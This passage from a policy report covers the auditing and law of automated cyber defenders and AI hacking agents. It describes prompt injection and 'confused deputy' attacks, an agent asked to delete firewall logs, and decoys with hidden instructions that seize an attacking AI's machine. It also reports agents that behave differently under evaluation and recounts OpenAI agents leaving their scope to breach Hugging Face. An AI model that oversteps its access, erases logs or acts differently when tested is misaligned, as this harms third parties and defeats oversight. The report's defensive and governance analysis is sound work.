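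An auditor would find it hard to accept a penetration test that no person directed or reviewed under the card industry's guidance, which describes such testing as a manual process that may include automated tools. That limit is reasonable for now. A qualified tester who sets the scope, reviews the findings and signs the report can still let AI do most of the searching. DORA's threat-led tests need people more, because they also examine whether the firm's defenders notice a stealthy attacker, and GPT-6 Astra was barely better than its predecessor at evading detection. Cheap AI tests are best used between the yearly human-led ones.

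### Gaming, broken services and small organisations

Organizations may be tempted to manipulate any measure that is published. Suppose a company fixes 990 trivial flaws in two days each and leaves ten critical ones open for 60 days. Its average of 2.6 days would look excellent. Under CISA's directive, an agency could record an exposed machine as unexposed or leave it out of the inventory. In Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs asked who, given the deep cuts to CISA, would make sure that agencies assess risk properly instead of ticking a box.

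CISA can partly check what agencies declare, because it scans their public addresses itself. When it announced the directive, CISA (2026) said agencies must keep that scanning in place and confirm their exposed addresses every quarter. Outsiders can't check internal machines this way, so for those, auditors should ask for the slowest repairs in each risk group, which are harder to hide than an average, and compare the inventory with network traffic.

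Patching quickly also carries risks. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and PHP's first fix was incomplete. A three-day limit leaves time to patch a few machines, watch them for some hours and then patch the rest, if the organisation has prepared. Where a failed patch could hurt someone, as in a hospital, isolating the machine may be safer. CISA treats the patch as the normal remedy and tells agencies with severe difficulties to contact it. Auditors should accept documented isolation as a pass only if there is a date for the permanent repair.

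Small organisations have the least chance of meeting such deadlines. When the PHP fix came out, many operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, according to InfoQ. Six days later, more than 10 million of 42 million PHP services on the internet had the patch, by a count Greig cites. CISA's directive does not bind private companies, but in *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026), IANS Research expects insurers to adopt parts of it. Government customers may also pass on its deadlines by contract.

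A firm with no security staff cannot answer four questions about every flaw on every machine or do forensic triage. It can keep a list of what it exposes to the internet, turn on automatic software updates and pay a hosting company to maintain the rest. Insurers and auditors should accept those steps in place of a patching department. They should examine the hosting company more strictly, because it serves many such customers. Automatic updates would probably have done more to protect the invented shop in July than its three clean audit results did.

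## How can an automated defender be audited?

An audit of a whole organisation can confirm that it has an automated defender and that somebody is responsible for it. Judging what the tool did in a particular incident is harder. If the tool disconnected a server before anyone on duty saw the alarm, the auditor will find no human approval to check. The auditor can still assess whether people had set sensible limits beforehand and whether the records are good enough to reconstruct what happened.

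Yazdinejad and colleagues call this problem the governance latency gap. It arises when a system can stay safe only by acting faster than people can judge, authorise or account for the action, as in their example of the compromised substation.

### Limits set in advance

Yazdinejad and colleagues propose four principles: limits on what the tool may do, thresholds at which it must involve a person, records that outsiders can audit, and coordination with neighbouring operators, including those across a border.

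The limits form an "autonomy envelope", which resembles Ghanem's action envelope. The operator writes down which actions the tool may take, which equipment it must never touch, how long an action may last unless a person renews it, and what it should do if its sensors fail. A grid operator might let the tool isolate part of the network and filter traffic, but forbid it from changing the settings of protection relays, the devices that disconnect equipment when they detect a fault.

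The thresholds fit into one rule. The tool must escalate to a person if

*t* > *T*, or confidence < τC, or risk > τR, or externality > τX.

Here *t* is presumably how long the tool has been acting on its own, and externality means the effect on other organisations. *T* and the three τ values are limits that the operator sets. Breaching any one of these limits is enough to require escalation, so a tool that is 97% confident of an attack must still escalate if the traffic it wants to block also serves a neighbouring utility.

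The tool escalates either by asking for permission or by switching to a mode with less authority. Asking is useless when the decision has to be made in milliseconds, so an auditor should test the reduced mode as thoroughly as the normal one. The auditor should also check that the tool's confidence scores are accurate, because an overconfident tool will rarely escalate. About nine in ten of the alarms it rated 90% likely to be attacks should have turned out to be attacks. Yazdinejad and colleagues suggest measuring missed and unnecessary escalations, but they don't say what rates would be acceptable.

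### SecODD's envelope and override test

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, turn similar ideas into checks that a tool can pass or fail. They borrow from the regulation of self-driving cars, where an "operational design domain" is the set of conditions in which a car may drive itself. Their security version is

ODD_sec ⊆ A × T × D × P.

In words, the envelope is a list of permitted combinations of assets (A), times (T), data sensitivity (D) and defensive responses (P). They give an example for a company's security operations centre:

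| Dimension | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Computers outside live production; isolated test accounts | Production access roles; services that customers use |
| Times | Normal supervised operation; approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations, software releases and change freezes |
| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data; trade secrets |
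| Responses | Observe, alert, slow traffic, isolate one computer | Revoke credentials across the whole organisation; change policies that affect several customers |

The rules for an automated defender can permit more actions in an emergency. For example, they might let it temporarily isolate a production server when there are strong signs of ransomware and fresh proof that the systems supplying the evidence are intact. Auditors should examine such exceptions closely, because an attacker may be able to fake the emergency.

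SecODD also gives the tool four control states. It can advise, take reversible actions, take high-impact actions that somebody authorised in advance, or halt. For each state *s* and time *t*, Kang and colleagues define the probability of intervention:

P_int(*s*, *t*) = Pr[qualified override within τO | *s*, *t*].

The company uses staff response times, on-call records and tests of the override channel to estimate the chance that a qualified person can override the tool within a time limit, τO.

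The time *t* matters a lot. Suppose staff could override the tool quickly enough in 99% of cases during a 40-hour working week, but in only 60% of cases at night and on weekends. The average over the whole week would be 69%, but an auditor who held every drill on a weekday afternoon would report 99%. Attackers can choose to strike at night, when the rate is 60%.

After 20 override drills without a failure, an auditor can be 95% confident only that an override will succeed more than about 86% of the time. Showing a success rate above 95% with the same confidence takes 59 drills without a failure. Few companies will interrupt their staff that often for one tool, but they can add real overrides to the count if they also record the ones that fail.

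Kang and colleagues list seven conditions for what they call a "Mitigation Safe Harbor". It is a set of evidence that an owner took due care and, despite its name, offers no legal immunity.

| Condition | What an auditor would look for |
|---|---|
| Declared envelope | A dated version of the permitted combinations and the forbidden actions |
| Human control | Override times; advance authorisation and later review of high-impact actions |
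| Independent evaluation | Results of simulated attacks, and of "shadow mode", in which the tool makes decisions but does not carry them out |
| Tamper-evident logs | The share of required records available, and an unbroken chain of hashes |
| Timely updates | Safety-critical updates installed by the vendor's deadline |
| Working override and rollback | Regular rehearsals, recovery times, and at least two independent ways to halt the tool |
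| Incident reports | Reports to a competent registry after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days |

After an incident, a formula combines the results:

L = α × 1[action outside the envelope] + β × (1 − P_int) + γ × 1[a condition violated].

A 1 followed by a bracketed statement equals one if the statement is true and zero if it is false. L measures how strongly the evidence points to the organisation that deployed the tool. Policymakers would set the weights α, β and γ. Kang and colleagues do not intend L for calculating damages, and say the weights need calibrating with data from real security operations centres.

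### A false alarm during a migration

In SecODD's main scenario, a tool detects bulk file renaming on a critical application server. This is a typical sign of ransomware, so the tool isolates the server, ends users' sessions and freezes a service principal (an account that software uses to identify itself). But the renaming was part of an approved migration, and the isolation disrupts a service that customers use.

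| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Was the action inside the envelope? | Fail | The tool's envelope did not include the migration window |
| Was the evidence complete? | Pass | At least 95% of the required records were available |
| Could a person have intervened in time? | Pass | The 95th-percentile override time was within the limit |
| Could the company recover? | Pass | It had rehearsed the rollback |

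If all the weights are 1, P_int is 0.95, and the company met all seven conditions, L is 1.05. Almost all of that comes from the action outside the envelope. Kang and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the company, which had not connected its schedule of changes to the tool, but also to a supplier whose detection was too sensitive. They would limit the tool to giving advice whenever information about planned changes is missing, and require two independent signs of ransomware before it isolates anything.

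Customers still had an outage even though all three checks were passed. The override check shows that somebody could have stopped the tool, and the recovery check shows that the company could undo the isolation. The 95% threshold for evidence is also lenient if the missing 5% includes the record that explains the decision.

The human-control result depends on a questionable classification of the whole response as reversible. SecODD elsewhere lists freezing a service principal on a critical workload as an example of a high-impact action. High-impact actions that affect identities or customer-facing systems need approval from two people, and the scenario mentions no such approval. If the response were classified as high-impact, the tool would have failed the human-control check too. An auditor should therefore classify a playbook by its most serious step.

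In a second scenario, a clock drifts during maintenance, so employees' one-time login codes stop working. The tool misclassifies the failed logins as an attack and revokes credentials across the organisation before involving a person. The tool fails both the envelope check and the human-control check. Kang and colleagues would remove this power and limit the tool to milder responses, such as slowing login attempts or asking for further proof of identity.

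Both scenarios are thought experiments, so the passes and failures follow from what Kang and colleagues assumed, not from measurements of a tool in live operation. The exercise shows that an auditor could apply the checks to a described incident, but it can't show that companies that pass them have fewer or shorter outages. A reasonable next step would be to run the same tool in shadow mode at several companies, which would show, without disrupting anything, how often it would have acted outside its envelope.

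### What the log must hold

Any reconstruction depends on the log. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), a White House memo known as M-26-14, sets the current rules for US civilian agencies. It aims to let agencies spot and respond to suspicious activity in real time and investigate intrusions afterwards. The table compares its minimum requirements with what an investigator would need after an automated action.

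| Question | What the log must hold | Does the memo require it? |
|---|---|---|
| What changed, and when? | Affected systems and data, the identity used, synchronised times | Yes |
| What did the tool see? | The original alert, and context such as planned maintenance | Partly; it covers suspicious activity but not maintenance plans |
| Why did it choose that action? | Versions of the model, prompt, policy and playbook; its confidence; the other actions it considered | No |
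| Could a person have stopped it? | When staff saw the alarm, and any approval or override | No |
| When was the action undone? | Start and end of the restoration | Partly, where this shows up as a change to a system |

The memo mentions AI as a tool for attackers and as an aid to analysing logs, but does not address the actions of AI agents. CISA's accompanying technical guidance, the logging reference architecture, goes somewhat further. According to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*, CISA treats an AI system's output as derived data, not an authoritative record of events. Agencies should keep the link to the original record, with enough detail for "review, reproduction, and challenge of the result". Actions with material operational, legal or privacy consequences should remain subject to human review.

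Treating the output as derived data is sensible because a language model's explanation of its own action may be wrong. Exact reproduction may also be impossible, since the same model can respond differently to the same input. An auditor could instead replay the recorded inputs 100 times and report how often the tool isolated the server. The original action was typical of the tool if this happened 97 times, but if it happened only four times, the tool's behaviour is hard to predict.

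Vought's memo requires agencies to keep logs immediately searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. But its maturity scale asks for only three months of searchable logs at the "Advanced" level, and for six months only at the level above. An agency could therefore report itself as "Advanced" without meeting the memo's minimum. Agencies must reach "Advanced" within 320 days of the release of CISA's logging architecture. *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026) dates the release to 20 August 2026, so the deadline is 6 July 2027.

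Keeping logs for six months is plenty for investigating a system isolated by mistake, because people notice that at once. A year may be too short if an attacker slowly corrupts the data from which the tool learns what is normal. A log that names a model version is much less useful if the vendor has deleted that version, so the owner needs the vendor to keep old versions for as long as the owner keeps the logs.

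Many agencies have struggled with basic logging. According to Federal News Network, government auditors found in 2023 that 20 of 23 agencies had missed a deadline under the previous logging memo. M-26-14 cancelled that memo three months before CISA's new guidance was ready. In CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging*, Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objected that this gave agencies a reason not to budget for logging in the meantime.

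Keeping detailed records of AI decisions would add to the cost. Agencies could limit the added cost by keeping full records of every action that changed something and every case that came close to a threshold, and only a sample of the rest.

### Who may alter the log?

The cyber agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain advise running AI agents in environments where they cannot write to logs. Their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), illustrates the danger with an agent that installs updates and has broad access to files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies want any request to delete logs held until a person approves it.

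A separate program therefore has to record what the tool does. For high-impact tools, Kang and colleagues recommend a one-way channel, so that records can leave the tool's environment but nothing can come back to change them. They also recommend that each record include a hash of the one before it, so that changing an old record breaks the chain of hashes from that point on.

Someone who controls the entire log can recalculate the hash chain after altering it, so the owner should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as the auditor. Vought's memo requires regular hashing from the "Advanced" level upward but does not say who should hold the hashes. An intact chain also doesn't prove that the recorder captured everything. To test that, an auditor could trigger several harmless actions without warning and check whether they all appear in the log.

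### China's agent guidelines

On 8 May, three Chinese authorities issued a document on AI agents that Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes as implementation guidelines. *Policy Pulse* described it differently in July, reporting that Chinese rules for AI agents had taken effect on the 15th and required more human approval for actions with greater consequences. The July date may come from separate measures on human-like AI services, such as companion apps, which took effect on 15 July according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

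The translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* divides decisions into those that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those that the agent may make alone. This passage does not mention how serious a decision's consequences are, but a later one bases the level of regulation on the setting and potential impact. In sensitive sectors, regulators decide where agents may be used and can require filing, testing and recalls. Office and entertainment uses rely mostly on self-assessment and industry rules.

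The guidelines also give users the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them. For a defensive action that takes milliseconds, a final say can only mean the power to reverse it. The authorities want to explore blockchain and similar technologies for keeping traceable records in important uses. An official quoted in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) named unauthorised actions and loss of control among the reasons for the guidelines. SecODD is meant to measure these risks, but the Chinese passages on decisions and behaviour set no time limit for an override and no test of whether it works.

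### When an attacker provokes the defender

SecODD's mass lockout began with a faulty clock, but an attacker could cause a similar one by entering wrong codes for hundreds of employees. An intruder with access to one server could make the automated defender take that server offline by renaming files in bulk. In both cases the defender causes the outage, and the attacker needs less access than they would to cause it directly.

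Attackers can also corrupt what the tool reads through prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that a language model processes, such as an email or a log entry. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn of the "confused deputy", a trusted agent that someone with few privileges manipulates into doing things they could not do themselves. The log may look normal because it shows an authorised agent using its own permissions. Each record should therefore include the request or data that prompted the action. The agencies' scenarios are illustrations and do not show how often such attacks happen.

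Some protections against false alarms give attackers new opportunities. If the tool only recommends actions during a migration, an attacker who can edit the maintenance calendar can switch off automatic containment before releasing ransomware. Requiring two signs of an attack also means missing more attacks. Suppose each sign appears in 1% of harmless cases and 90% of real attacks. If the signs are independent, requiring both cuts false alarms from 1% to 0.01% of harmless cases but lowers detection from 90% to 81% of attacks. An intruder who controls the server may be able to fake both signs, so at least one should come from another system, such as the backup service.

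A cap on the number of actions limits the damage even when the attacker controls all the inputs. If a company with 2,000 computers lets its tool isolate at most 20 at a time, an attacker can use the tool to disconnect only 1% of them. But if real ransomware reaches 200 computers, the tool can isolate only a tenth of them before it needs a person. The cap should therefore count ordinary computers separately from the few servers that everything else depends on.

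An auditor could hire testers to make the defender harm an isolated copy of the company's systems. The tests below combine the agencies' warnings with SecODD's scenarios.

| What the tester does | What a sound defender does |
|---|---|
| Enters wrong login codes for hundreds of accounts | Slows or challenges the logins, without revoking everyone's credentials |
| Makes hostile traffic appear to come from an important supplier | Asks a person before cutting off the supplier |
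| Adds a false migration to the calendar, then simulates ransomware | Checks the entry against a second source and alerts a person at once |
| Hides an instruction in an email or log entry | Ignores the instruction, and the log preserves it |
| Uses the tool's own account to try to delete records | Blocks the attempt and raises an alert |

The audit report should state how much access the tester needed for each test and how long the resulting outage lasted. The access matters because a defender that only a senior administrator can provoke into causing an outage is much safer than one that any outsider can provoke from the login page.

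One successful run proves little, because the tool may respond differently next time. If a trick works on the tool 2% of the time, the tool would still pass ten tests in a row 82% of the time. Auditors would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. The agencies also warn that language-model agents may change their behaviour during evaluation. Auditors should therefore concentrate on limits outside the model, such as the cap and the tool's access rights, which hold however the model behaves.

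### Is human approval only a formality?

When an automated defender has to act within milliseconds, a person cannot meaningfully approve each action, and the owner should not claim otherwise. Even when there are minutes to spare, an analyst with hundreds of proposals to review may approve them all without reading them. Mohsin and colleagues cite a survey in which security teams ignored two thirds of their alerts, and such teams are unlikely to study every request from a tool.

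Kang and colleagues partly accept the objection. They argue that a dashboard counts as oversight only if a qualified person can understand the action and override it in time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are more cautious. They want a person to approve any high-impact action beforehand and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. On that advice, a language-model agent should not isolate production servers by itself. The guidance mainly concerns language-model agents, so a grid operator could still use a fixed playbook to cut off a substation.

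Whether to wait for approval depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *W* the extra damage from waiting if it is, and *M* the damage from a mistaken action. If a person would decide correctly after the wait, acting at once is better when

*p* > *M* / (*M* + *W*).

Suppose waiting five minutes during a real attack costs $50,000. If mistakenly isolating an office server costs $10,000, the tool should act at once whenever the alarm is more than 17% likely to be real. If a mistake would stop a factory and cost $1 million, the threshold is 95%. The company can estimate these costs before any attack, and the auditor can check whether the envelope reflects them. Financial estimates are a poor guide to actions that could injure a hospital patient if taken by mistake, and the envelope should exclude those actions unless the staff have agreed on a safe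 fallback.

Two approvals make sense for rare actions with serious consequences, but one qualified person should always be enough to halt an automated defender. If each of two supervisors has a 90% chance of responding in time, and their chances are independent, an action that needs both can be approved in time 81% of the time, while a halt that needs only one succeeds 99% of the time. The halt procedure should also specify what happens to the blocks already in place, since lifting them all could let an intruder back in.

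An auditor can measure whether staff are approving the tool's proposals without checking them. A record in which staff approved every proposal is ambiguous, because the tool may have been right each time. The company could occasionally insert a clearly wrong proposal, such as isolating a server during a migration listed on the same screen, and block it from taking effect if somebody approves it. If staff approve most of these, the auditor should stop counting their approval as a safeguard. The company should then reduce the number of proposals until staff can read them, or remove the most harmful actions from those the tool is allowed to take.

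## What may an automated tool lawfully do to someone else's system?

A company can give an automated tool wide powers over its own network. On anyone else's network the tool needs the owner's permission or some other legal authority, and acting without either can be a crime. But hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*). That assumption is hard to apply when a person has permission to attack one system with an AI tool and the tool enters another.

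### When a tool leaves its scope

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or beyond the access allowed, to obtain information. Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 forbids making a computer do something in order to gain access that the person knows is unauthorised. Both laws cover a criminal who tells an AI agent to break into a bank's computers.

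Suppose instead that a penetration tester has permission to attack a client's systems, but the tester's AI tool gets into a supplier's server. The first three rows below adapt scenarios from *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory on US law by the law firm Alston & Bird. The fourth row and the British column are inferences from the wording of the two Acts.

| What the tester did | US Act | UK Act |
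|---|---|---|
| Told the tool to enter the supplier's server | Probably an offence | Probably an offence |
| Told a tool known to stray to get the data by any route | Unsettled; may depend on how foreseeable the entry was | Unsettled; the tester must have known the access was unauthorised |
| Set clear limits, which the tool unexpectedly broke | Intent is hard to prove | Intent and knowledge are hard to prove |
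| Saw the tool inside the supplier's server and let it continue | A much stronger case from that moment | A much stronger case from that moment |

Switching off the logs would not protect the tester, because US courts can treat "willful blindness", a deliberate effort not to learn the facts, as knowledge.

Some lawyers think the CFAA already covers careless testing. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) argues that a company may be reckless if it disables a capable model's safeguards, sets it to exploit flaws and leaves it a route to the internet. OpenAI did roughly this in July, when its models broke into Hugging Face. However, the provision the paper cites applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result, so recklessness about the access itself is not enough.

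Their best-known precedent has the same weakness. In 1991 an appeals court upheld Robert Morris's conviction for releasing a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers. Morris had not directed each step, but he had meant the program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI says it had no such intention.

The British Act has a similar limit. Recklessness can be enough for the offence of impairing a computer, but the accused must still know that their conduct is unauthorised. The law firm Mishcon de Reya therefore sees a possible gap in the law for people who negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause harm.

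US courts have begun to settle who "accesses" a computer when an AI agent acts for a user. Perplexity's web browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the assistant is a tool and that the user accesses Amazon's site. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) stresses that the user's own browser contacted Amazon, while Perplexity's servers only sent it instructions. The result might differ if a developer's servers contact the target directly. In a comment on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now pursue the users. By the same reasoning, the tester rather than the tool accessed the supplier's server. However, the court did not have to decide what a user intends when an agent goes too far.

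It is also unsettled whether a company that knows of earlier incidents can still say it did not know its tool would intrude. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes the lawyer Elimu Kajunju, who thinks only the first company to suffer such an incident could say so. Suppose a tool intrudes on someone else's system once in 1,000 runs and a company runs it 10,000 times a year. The company can expect about ten intrusions a year but cannot predict when they will happen or who the victims will be. The Justice Department's guidance seems to require more than this general expectation, because prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time what made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not look to a CFAA charge for these cases.

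Prosecution also looks unlikely for practical reasons. FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models to commit crimes, according to *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026). None of the July incidents fits that description.

Civil suits may therefore resolve more of this question. Since January, a California law has barred defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". The nonprofit LASST relies on that law in a suit accusing OpenAI of breaking the state's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST must still prove that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face or caused the access, as the computer crime law requires. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

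California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, calling its practices a public nuisance, a claim that depends less on intent. He asks a judge to order changes and take the profits from those practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

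Senators Hawley and Murphy have proposed changing the CFAA. Their bill would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). "Should have known" is much easier to prove than intent. Because almost every capable model can now hack, it may be too easy to prove for a criminal charge, and most of the argument would be about which safeguards are reasonable. The bill also faces political resistance, and Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party and the White House.

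### Research with an AI tool

A company that offers a safe harbour usually promises not to sue researchers who test in good faith, stay within a stated scope and report what they find. The promise covers only the company's own systems, so it doesn't protect a researcher whose tool reaches a supplier's. It also does not bind prosecutors, although the US Justice Department has had a policy since 2022 of not prosecuting good-faith research.

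Neither kind of protection depends on whether the researcher used AI, unless a company's terms ban automated testing. The harder question is whether the researcher took enough care to avoid harm. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) argues that older testing tools had a known list of actions, a defined target and trained users, and that AI agents loosen all three limits. Researchers have a good claim to have acted carefully if they use controls outside the model to block every out-of-scope address, keep full logs and watch the run. That claim is weak if they start an agent overnight with unrestricted internet access.

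US copyright law has a separate exemption for researchers who need to get around software locks. Four petitioners have asked to renew it for another three years, and *Policy Pulse* found no opposition on file in early September. The exemption does not authorise anyone to enter someone else's computer.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act has no equivalent defence. An amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would only require the government to report within a year on whether researchers need one, and a House of Lords committee sat on 1 and 3 September without reaching it. The government wants to put a defence in a separate National Security Bill, which it had not published by July. In December 2025, Portugal introduced an exemption for research that meets conditions such as reporting flaws promptly and causing no disruption.

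New AI laws add an indirect risk for security researchers. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten bills, four of them already law, in seven US states. None creates an offence for researchers or gives them a safe harbour. The bills require large developers to plan for catastrophic misuse, which may lead developers to refuse more requests from researchers. Michigan's bill, for example, covers any cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model", whether or not the system's owner agreed to it.

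Like California's SB 53, the other bills apply only to disasters, so ordinary research falls far below their thresholds for deaths and damage. Disclose.io worries that developers will restrict any capability that could in theory reach those thresholds. That is plausible, but developers refused requests involving such capabilities before the bills existed, and Disclose.io calls the effect an inference. Connecticut has the best wording, because it defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation. Other states could copy that definition and add that developers need not treat an authorised test as misuse.

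### Defence that reaches outside the network

Companies may defend their own systems, but neither Act gives a private victim a right to break into the attacker's. The table shows how the law in the United States and Britain probably treats common measures, as inferred from the two Acts.

| Measure | Example | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Refuse traffic from an address | Lawful on one's own network, though a contract may limit cutting off a customer |
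| Decoys | Set up a fake server or password | Generally lawful; privacy law may limit what the owner records |
| Misleading text | A decoy file tells an attacking AI that it has already reached its goal | Probably lawful |
| Tracking code | A stolen document reports its location when someone opens it | Uncertain, because the code runs on another person's computer |
| Harmful instructions | Hidden text tells the attacking AI to delete its own files | Probably an offence |
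| Entry | Log in to the attacker's server and delete stolen data | An offence without permission or legal authority |

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 supports this division. It lets companies use defensive measures on their own systems and on those of others who consent, but excludes measures that damage or break into any other system. Congress has extended the Act only to 11 December 2026.

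Planted instructions can fall on either side of that line. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes decoy services that hid instructions in their replies to an attacking AI. One version trapped the AI in an endless task. Another got it to open a connection that gave the defender control of the attacker's machine. The system succeeded more than 95% of the time against models from 2024, but it may work less often against newer ones.

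The endless task wastes the attacker's time and money inside the defender's own network. The second version takes over another computer, and the fact that the attacker's AI typed the command probably doesn't protect the defender from liability. One part of the CFAA covers anyone who intentionally causes damage without authorisation by knowingly transmitting "information" or a "command", which could include a sentence in plain English.

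The rules on access fit less well. The University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab says hacking law generally requires someone to break in or bypass security, so tricking a machine may not qualify. *Ignore Prior Instructions*, an article in the Cornell Policy Review, argues that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act needs expanding to cover hidden instructions. Criminals use the same trick against companies' AI assistants, so Congress has reason to act. If it does, it should exempt text that a defender keeps on its own system and that only misleads or delays an intruder. Otherwise, a law against attacks on AI agents could outlaw an inexpensive defence.

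Innocent agents, including a customer's shopping assistant or an authorised tester's tool, may also read planted text. Defenders should therefore put it only where no legitimate visitor has reason to go, such as behind a fake administrator password.

### What governments may do, and whom they may ask

Japan's parliament passed two active cyber defence laws in May 2025. They allow police to enter a server used for an attack and disable it before serious harm occurs. The prime minister can call in the armed forces to do the same against a highly organised foreign attack on important systems. An independent commission normally approves each operation in advance, and officials consult the foreign minister before acting on a server abroad. These powers must take effect by November 2026.

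Private companies get no power to enter anyone's server. They supply information, and operators of critical infrastructure must report certain intrusions. This leaves the decision to enter a server with officials who answer to the commission, but it takes time. In an emergency, the authorities may act first and inform the commission afterwards. If automated attacks make most cases urgent, that exception could become the norm. The commission should publish the share of operations it approved beforehand.

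The CFAA exempts lawfully authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but it has no exemption for companies acting alone. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the White House promised incentives for private firms to identify and disrupt hostile networks. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross later said he did not mean companies running offensive campaigns. In June, Executive Order 14409 directed prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to enter computers illegally, which could include a company that struck back with an AI tool.

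Some members of Congress want to go further. Bills in 2017 and 2019 would have let victims who notified the FBI act outside their own networks to identify an attacker or disrupt an attack, but neither passed. A 2025 House proposal would revive letters of marque, the licences governments once gave privateers, for use against cybercriminals.

AI agents working for a government can still get out of control. An article in Just Security warns that losing control of agents assigned to attack real targets for a government could have much worse consequences than the Hugging Face case, including escalation between states.

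### Should private defenders strike back automatically?

Supporters of counterattacks have a serious case. OpenAI's models took about 17,000 actions against Hugging Face in under two days, or roughly one every ten seconds, and no police force can respond at that pace. Many criminals live where foreign police cannot reach them. A counterattack might also delete stolen files before anyone sells them and make attacks more expensive.

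These benefits are smaller than they look. A defender can block the traffic without a counterattack. An attacker whose AI runs on a rented server can start again on another within minutes, and deleting a file helps little if another copy exists.

The same case shows how easily a victim that strikes back could hit the wrong target. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not publicly identify its own models as the source until 21 July. An automatic counterattack before then might have damaged a company that had not meant to attack anyone, or a third party whose system the models had passed through.

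Better tracing would not solve this, because attackers often send their traffic through hijacked machines. Suppose, using invented rates, that a defender traces the sending machine correctly 95% of the time, and 80% of those machines belong to other victims. Out of 1,000 counterattacks, 760 would hit a hijacked machine, 50 would hit a machine with no part in the attack, and 190 would reach the attacker's own. The hijacked machines could include a hospital server still in use for patient care.

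Two automated systems could also attack each other. If one company's tool misclassifies a routine scan as an attack and strikes back, the other company's tool will detect a real attack and may do the same. If every action provokes two more, the tenth round alone contains 1,024 actions. At one round per second, that round arrives before anyone on duty has read the first alert. A criminal could start the exchange by sending hostile traffic from one company's network to the other's. Each company could cap its own tool's responses but could not rely on the other to do so.

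Private companies should remain legally barred from automatically entering other people's machines. Courts already offer a slower alternative. In 2025 Microsoft used a court order to seize about 2,300 web domains behind Lumma, a program that steals passwords, and the FBI used warrants to remove Chinese spying software from more than 4,000 American computers. A judge considered the effect on other people before each operation.

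For faster attacks, companies could automate the request for help. The company hosting an attacking server usually has a contractual right to disconnect it, so the host does not need to break in. A defender's tool could send the host the relevant records within seconds. The host should check them against its own traffic before acting, because otherwise someone could easily use a forged request to take a competitor offline.

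## Do international cyber norms still work when machines act?

National hacking laws apply to people and companies, but governments also break into each other's networks. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms for state behavior, and the General Assembly called on all states to follow them. ICT4Peace's *Global Cyber Security and permanent Mechanism* (2026) calls the experts' report the chief output of the UN's past work on cyber security.

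Three of the norms ask for restraint. States should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, harm its emergency response teams, or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. The other eight ask states to:

- cooperate on security
- consider all relevant information before blaming anyone for an incident
- help each other against criminals and terrorists
- respect human rights online
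- protect their own critical infrastructure
- respond to requests for help
- keep supply chains sound
- encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities

### What the UN's new body said about AI

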